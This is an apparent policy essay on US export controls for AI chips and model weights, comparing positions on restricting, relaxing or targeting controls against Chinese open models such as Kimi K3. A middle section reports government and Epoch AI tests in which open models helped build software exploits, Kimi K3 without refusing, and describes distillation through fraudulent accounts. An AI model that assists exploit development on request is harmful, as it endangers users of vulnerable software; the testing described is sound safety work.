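There is hardly any public evidence on military use. Armed forces do not announce how many copies of a model they run or which projects they have cancelled for lack of chips. Purchasing documents that named a particular chip, or accepted a weaker one as a substitute, would help show whether the controls limit military use. Without such evidence, the claim that they limit the Chinese army's use of AI rests on calculations of how many chips widespread use would require.

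### One dangerous task

A small group doesn't need a training run or millions of users to break into a computer. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the first government test of Kimi K3's hacking skills, used the ExploitBench benchmark, which gives a model a known flaw in a program and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American models and failed at the hardest levels. But it beat Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which CAISI thought was probably the best open model when it came out. Kimi K3 also helped with the attacks without refusing.

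CAISI warns that its estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is less certain than those for other models because it rests on this one benchmark of 41 tasks. A later experiment by Epoch AI came closer to a real attack. Programmers often publish the code that fixes a security flaw before the repaired program reaches users, and anyone who reads the fix can work out where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, another open model, turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases before users had received the updates. Each exploit required only one click from the victim. The cost was roughly $1,000, and even if that was the cost of each exploit, all six would have cost far less than one advanced AI chip. Epoch AI's researchers know how to set up such a test, so an unskilled group might need more time and money.

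None of this requires a controlled input. GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 are free to download. Lambert and Brand note that just loading Kimi K3 takes a whole server of B300s. Such a server normally holds eight chips, so at late-November prices it would rent for about $58 an hour, or $1,400 a day. Eight chips is far below the threshold in the November rule, which also applies only to customers from certain countries. The defences against distillation are irrelevant too, because the group uses a finished model and trains nothing.

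Tighter control of American open weights would probably not have helped much either. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 on the index that Raschka used, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Ergo might still be better at some particular dangerous task.

Such a group can do only as much as the best open model's ability at the task, its own skill and the speed of defenders allow. A browser maker that gets a fix to users within a day of publishing it leaves attackers very little time, however good their model is. Chip controls and defences against distillation affect the group only indirectly, through their effect on Moonshot and Z.AI. If those companies publish their next models six months late, criminals get them six months late too, but they can keep using the models they already have.

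### Whether the controls made Chinese developers stronger

Some observers draw the opposite lesson from the same facts. They think the controls mainly created better competitors, by forcing Chinese developers to do more with less and giving them a reason to use Chinese chips. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes researchers who saw no evidence that Moonshot had distilled an American model and pointed to its technical innovations instead. Moonshot credits original improvements to Kimi K3's architecture.

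The first half of this argument has a plausible mechanism. Epoch AI observes that a company with few chips has more reason to gamble on unproven methods that might save computing, while one planning an enormous training run will prefer methods it trusts, because a failure would be so expensive. DeepSeek developed several widely admired techniques while short of chips. Z.AI may have provided another example on 23 November, when it released GLM-5.4 to fill the gap left by GLM-5.5. GLM-5.4 has only 750 billion parameters, but Z.AI claims a new design lets it match models three or four times larger.

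The best evidence for the second half is Meituan's LongCat model. Its developers say they trained it entirely on Chinese chips, and Lambert and Brand think this is very likely true. If Moonshot goes ahead with its plan to discuss training on Chinese chips, that would be a direct response to losing Nvidia's chips.

But Chinese companies might be efficient for other reasons. A Moonshot engineer told Lambert that it helps to be catching up, since a follower can skip the leader's failed experiments. Their staff also cost less. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. And Google and OpenAI, which have far more computing, produced many of the biggest breakthroughs, including the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and the first reasoning models, which suggests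 that scarcity isn't the main source of good ideas.

Even if the controls did make Chinese developers more efficient, they could still have slowed them down. Suppose the controls cut a company's computing by a factor of *c* and the shortage makes it *e* times more efficient than it would otherwise have been. Its position compared with a world without controls is then

*e* ÷ *c*.

If *c* were 4 and *e* were 2, both invented values, the company would have half the useful computing it would have had without the controls. The controls backfire only if *e* is larger than *c*. To gain on the Americans, the company must also keep its methods secret, but Chinese developers publish many of theirs. American companies cannot copy a Chinese chip industry as they can copy published methods, and as that industry grows, it permanently reduces *c*. The controls could therefore slow China for several years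 but still leave it less dependent on American chips than it would otherwise have been.

Telling these explanations apart requires comparing Chinese companies with developers that are short of computing for other reasons. France's Mistral and the university groups that build open models have far fewer chips than OpenAI, but export controls don't restrict them. If the computing these developers need to reach a given score has fallen as fast as it has for Chinese companies since 2022, scarcity or general progress explains the improvement and the controls added little. If Chinese companies have improved faster, especially soon after each tightening, the controls are more likely to be a cause.

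Chip purchases would also be evidence. If a Chinese company can buy either H200s or Huawei chips and chooses Huawei for its largest training run, it probably thinks the Huawei chips are good enough, unless officials in Beijing have told it what to buy. If it buys every H200 it can get, Chinese chips are still a poor substitute.

Kimi K4 will be an early test of the November rule. On Moonshot's usual schedule, it would come out in about January 2027, though much of the work for a January release would have been done before the rule. A release in the middle of the year would support the forecast that Reuters reported. If Moonshot then returns to a six-month interval using Chinese chips, the rule will have delayed one model and given the company a reason not to depend on Nvidia again.

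## Arguments for and against matching the controls

Chip controls still limit what Chinese developers can do, and anyone can download a model nearly as good as the best. People who accept both facts disagree about what the US government should do next. Some would restrict chips and leave models open, and others would extend the controls to model weights, hosted access and distillation. Critics of the whole approach would loosen the chip controls, and some lawyers would control only selected transactions.

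### Restrict chips and leave models open

Current American policy is close to controlling AI inputs but not outputs. BIS licenses chip exports, and the White House encourages companies to publish model weights. Supporters argue that chips are the part of AI development a government can control, and that the United States gains when people abroad build on American models.

*Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) finds that export controls on intangible goods have fared far worse than those on physical ones, which supports the argument that files are hard to control. But export rules on encryption influenced what most people used for years, because two companies supplied nearly all browsers. Very few companies hold the best unpublished weights today, so Sherman's comparison is a better argument against licensing published models than against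 guarding unpublished ones.

The case for wide use is harder to test. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* accepts that controls on chip-making equipment still delay China and raise its costs. It argues that restricting American open weights would probably not slow China and would push everyone else to Chinese models. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads over the past year, and developers have made more than 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Most universities, start-ups and governments cannot afford to train a leading model, so they will build on somebody else's.

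It is unclear how much power this gives the country that supplies the model. A developer cannot withdraw published weights or raise their price, and the essay concedes that downloads do not automatically become products or revenue. Influence might instead come from engineers' habit of choosing the next version of a model family they already know. An essay in Lawfare predicts that adopters will hedge too carefully for any country to win outright, but that an advantage held long enough will compound.

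Some people also argue that open American models keep China dependent. The reasoning, as CEPA describes it, is that the more Chinese companies use Western open models, the less they invest in their own. American officials rejected the same argument for chips, even though it is stronger there. A government can stop future shipments of chips, but nobody can stop a Chinese company from using weights it has already downloaded.

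The policy makes the most sense if the adversary is a state that needs many chips and the aim is to stay ahead of it. It offers almost no protection against a criminal group that needs only one working copy of a model.

### Extend the controls to weights, access and distillation

The opposing argument is that controls on inputs are wasted if outputs are unguarded. IAPS thinks that the chip controls have meaningfully constrained Chinese developers, but that distillation lets them approximate leading American models through an API. Besides the Entity List, it suggests sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. That law requires the President to impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions on foreigners who knowingly take part in or benefit from significant theft of trade secrets, if the theft seriously threatens national security or the economy. It also covers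 anyone who gives the thieves significant support, and this might include the resellers behind fraudulent accounts. One network of resellers controlled about 20,000 of the 24,000 accounts that Anthropic reported in February.

IAPS admits that treating a model's abilities as a trade secret would be a new reading of the law, and that people disagree about how much distillation helps. It favours acting as a precaution. Precaution is a good reason for measures that impose little burden, such as sharing information about false accounts, but a weaker one for sanctions that could disrupt American businesses using the sanctioned companies' open models.

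IAPS argues that the threat is military, citing an analysis of more than 9,000 Chinese army procurement requests from 2023 and 2024. The analysis found that the army was seeking to use AI, including DeepSeek's models. The requests are evidence of demand, but they don't show that distillation made those models good enough to use or that the army has enough chips to run them widely.

Chatham House proposes three layers of control: limits on the computing available for training powerful models, restrictions on which queries people can run and at what scale, and identity checks for cloud access to leading systems. Three layers should be harder to get round than one or two, but only if a rival has to pass through all of them. A rival can avoid the query restrictions and the identity checks by using published weights, and none of the layers covers publication.

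To close that route, a government would have to stop developers from publishing weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, points to another obstacle, which is the sanctions statute's exemption for informational materials. Courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Even if the government won in court, it would be restricting American open models that are behind the best Chinese open model.

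Stout also sees a moral hazard. If the government restricts open models while leading companies leave their APIs poorly guarded, it protects those companies from competition and gives them less reason to fix their own security.

Extending the controls makes sense for a government that wants to keep advanced abilities from both state laboratories and small groups. This holds only if those abilities are not available elsewhere, or if other suppliers will impose similar controls.

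### Relax the chip controls

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, call the chip controls "a cautionary tale, not a template". They argue that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening controls, and that denying China chips may have pushed it to build a cheaper, open and self-sufficient alternative. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. The 2026 figure excludes customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it overstates the Chinese share of all AI use.

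A narrower gap does not show that the controls caused the narrowing. Stout cites better evidence that controls encourage substitution. Ernest Liu and three colleagues studied a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China, and found that imports of the targeted goods fell in the short term. The affected Chinese companies and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the controlled technologies. The companies were clearly trying harder to develop replacements, but patents do not show how well those replacements worked.

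Relaxing the controls would preserve China's dependence only if Beijing allowed companies to buy the chips. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that after Washington approved limited H200 sales, Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying them, to create demand for Chinese chips. They take this as a sign that China is not putting the AI race above every other goal. Beijing's response also weakens the argument that selling chips would slow China's move to its own suppliers, since Beijing was willing to give up better chips to speed that move.

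Stout thinks the greater long-term danger is that companies around the world will adopt Chinese chips and the software written for them. China would need spare chips for this to happen on a large scale, and its factories cannot yet supply its own developers. The danger could become serious within several years, which is a reason to review the controls regularly.

These critics propose relaxing controls less than their arguments suggest. Graylin and Rosenwasser recommend keeping American models open to the world and regulating AI at home, but do not expressly call for lifting the chip controls. Stout would abandon controls that fail and impose serious costs, but would still monitor physical infrastructure. Chatham House agrees that Chinese laboratories adapt to shortages, but concludes that the United States and its partners need more kinds of control. Evidence of adaptation is therefore compatible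 with either relaxing controls or adding new ones.

Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, takes a middle view. He thinks controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and he would combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. Stout agrees that controls can delay China, so the two differ mainly over whether the delay justifies the drawbacks. The argument for relaxation is strongest for a government concerned with its share of world markets over a decade or more, and weakest for one that wants to delay the next few Chinese models.

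### Control only selected points

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of their models when they publish the weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

Controls are easier to apply before a model's weights are published, when officials can identify the developer, examine each proposed transfer and attach conditions to a licence. After publication, anyone who has the weights can pass them on, and the exclusion for published material removes most of the legal power to object. The obvious candidates for control are therefore shipments of advanced chips, transfers of unpublished weights, and large accounts that collect answers for distillation.

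For hosted models, officials could also concentrate on the most dangerous answers. Khawam and Schnabel warn in an earlier Just Security essay that a future model could act as a technical consultant, improving a weapon design over many exchanges and leaving little evidence that investigators could find independently. But officials assess foreign availability one item at a time under the existing rules, which do not suit models that can produce new information about radar in one answer and chip-making in the next.

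A separate Just Security essay recommends judging open models individually. Blanket export controls would require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access. Individual review could let most developers publish freely and let officials concentrate on models with unusual abilities.

All this depends on officials recognising a dangerous ability before release. Their tests may miss it, or users may discover it later by combining the model with other tools. A developer can also end the control by publishing the model, unless the government has the power to delay its release. Tech Policy Press argues that the US government's risk review should cover open-weight models, and reports that a campaign led by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association helped to exclude them. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the exclusion because people who download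 models need hardware to run them.

Selective control fits the aim of delaying an adversary's access to a particular ability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without human help. The adversary could be a foreign intelligence agency or a criminal group, as long as it cannot yet get the ability elsewhere. The delay lasts until another developer publishes an equivalent model, which may take only a few months.

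### How the positions do on the three tests

| Policy | Treats similar capabilities alike | Has no easy bypass | Fits its aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict chips, leave models open | No | For training and large-scale use, if smuggling and rental stay limited | Yes for a lead over a state; no for keeping one dangerous ability from a small group |
| Extend controls to weights, access and distillation | Mostly | Not while foreign open models are nearly as good | Only if other suppliers join |
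| Relax chip controls, leave models open | Mostly | Barely applies, because the policy blocks little | Only if Beijing lets companies buy the chips |
| Control selected points | By danger, but not by form | Until somebody publishes an equivalent | Yes, if officials identify the ability in time |

Some of the disagreement disappears once people state their aims. A police force worried about criminals will care about publication, while a defence ministry worried about the Chinese army may care more about chips, even if they agree on what Kimi K3 can do.

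Other disagreements are about facts. IAPS and Stout would probably still disagree about sanctions if they had the same aim, because they differ on how much export controls achieve and on their downsides. A reliable measurement of how much distillation contributes would help settle whether it warrants its own control. Evidence that Chinese chip production accelerated because of American controls would strengthen the case for relaxing them. The value of having foreigners build on a country's models is also a factual question, though it may take ten years to answer.

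The sources agree more about APIs. IAPS wants common defensive standards for model providers, Chatham House wants limits on access, and Stout thinks the provider is best placed to detect large-scale extraction because it sees accounts, payments and patterns of queries. They disagree about how much of this the government should require.

### Costs for other people

Wider output controls would affect many people who pose no threat. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite figures from MacroPolo, a research group, that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad. They say that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born. A ban on foreign access could therefore keep many engineers from the models they build. Some foreign-born employees are citizens or permanent residents and would not need licences, but replacing even a fifth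 of a specialised team would be difficult.

In June, allied customers learned how quickly they could lose access to Anthropic's models. The European Commission responded that US export controls on the models should not be discriminatory (Bertuzzi, 2026). R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the shutdown helped Chinese developers and showed foreign customers that Washington had a kill switch.

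Competitors used the order in their marketing. Japan's Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promoted it as a model that companies anywhere could download and run. Graylin and Rosenwasser call such announcements responses to American policy, but Z.AI could not have trained the model in a day, so only the timing and the advertising could have been a response. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have built national models on Qwen, which gives them an alternative if access to American models ends again.

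Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, warn that rules intended to prevent the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk. For example, a team testing whether a model gives dangerous biological advice may produce controlled information, and might then need a licence to show it to a foreign colleague who could help fix the model.

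Companies that build on open models depend on decisions in Beijing and Washington. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) says that losing Chinese models could hurt start-ups and research institutions around the world more than it would hurt the Chinese industry. In the United States, seven senators have asked the Commerce Department to scrutinise Chinese models, citing the costly removal of Huawei equipment from American phone networks. If new releases stopped, a company could keep running weights it had already downloaded, but it would eventually have to switch to another model. If a government banned the model, the company would have to switch at once.

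Defenders would also lose useful tools. Stout argues that paying $200 a month for a leading hosted model is not a realistic way to protect billions of devices, and that local open models may be the only economical way to screen emails for fraud and check computer logs on that scale. DARPA, the US military's research agency, released the security systems from its AI Cyber Challenge as open source. Attackers can use some of the same tools, so the benefit depends on how quickly defenders install them.

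### What allied governments control

The EU, the UK, Japan and the Netherlands also concentrate on inputs. The Netherlands and Japan license advanced lithography equipment. According to Mondaq, the EU's 2025 update to its common list added chip-making equipment, quantum technology and certain advanced computing circuits. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* describes the same changes, and neither summary mentions model weights. None of these governments appears to require an export licence for weights as such.

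The EU regulates weights through its AI Act, which is not an export law. TIMEWELL explains that under the act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider must protect the weights against cyberattack. The deleted American entry 4E091 started at ten times as many operations and applied its security conditions only to weights stored abroad. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 was trained with 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which would put it above the European threshold and below the American one. The European duty is meant to prevent theft and does not require a provider to refuse Chinese customers.

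Britain relies more on testing. It has no law comparable to the AI Act, though The Record reports that its AI Security Institute has become a reference point for governments evaluating advanced models. The EU plans to create its own testing capacity in 2027. These tests could help officials decide which models to control, but they do not stop anyone from exporting a model.

The EU could change its approach. The European Commission (2026) began an overall evaluation of the EU's export-control law in 2026, and a public consultation closed on 15 October. MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026) reports that the Commission sees a possible need to address emerging threats while reducing paperwork for businesses. A member state might act before the rest of the EU, because member states can require licences for items outside the common list. The Official Journal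 of the European Union (2026) publishes these national measures for exporters.

Agreement among more countries is harder to get. The Wassenaar Arrangement makes decisions by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block additions. Governments that want to go further have to coordinate their national lists.

### When only one country acts

China is developing its own output controls. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology, but excludes access through APIs, websites and apps, as well as technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would also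 prohibit exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and from AI agents used in defence, core government work or critical information systems.

Like the United States, China would leave hosted access and published technology mostly alone. Its draft would restrict some unpublished models more than the United States does, because BIS no longer has a list-based control on weights. The Chinese commerce ministry also promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests companies might need permission for some new releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing emphasizes openness and control equally and has not decided how to balance them.

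The United States can do a good deal on its own to control chips, because its foreign-direct-product rule extends American law to factories abroad, though it still needs Dutch and Japanese cooperation on equipment. It can do very little alone to control published model weights. Tech Policy Press warns that broad restrictions could lead developers to move to countries with looser rules, and officials would then know less about where models are going.

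If only the United States stopped its developers from publishing new weights, users would lose nothing immediately on the general index that Raschka used, because Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher than the best American open model. If only China did so, Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain available and American developers would probably overtake it within months. If both countries did so, open models could improve only as fast as developers elsewhere, such as France's Mistral, could manage with far fewer chips.

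Each country's control could therefore look useless when tested alone, even though the two together might considerably delay the spread of a dangerous ability. Using both would also take valuable tools away from everyone else, so an agreement limited to particular abilities would do less harm than one covering all advanced models. AsiaOne reports that in September the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI. They could use the dialogue to discuss which abilities neither wants published, but each would have to trust the other to restrain companies that gain customers by publishing.
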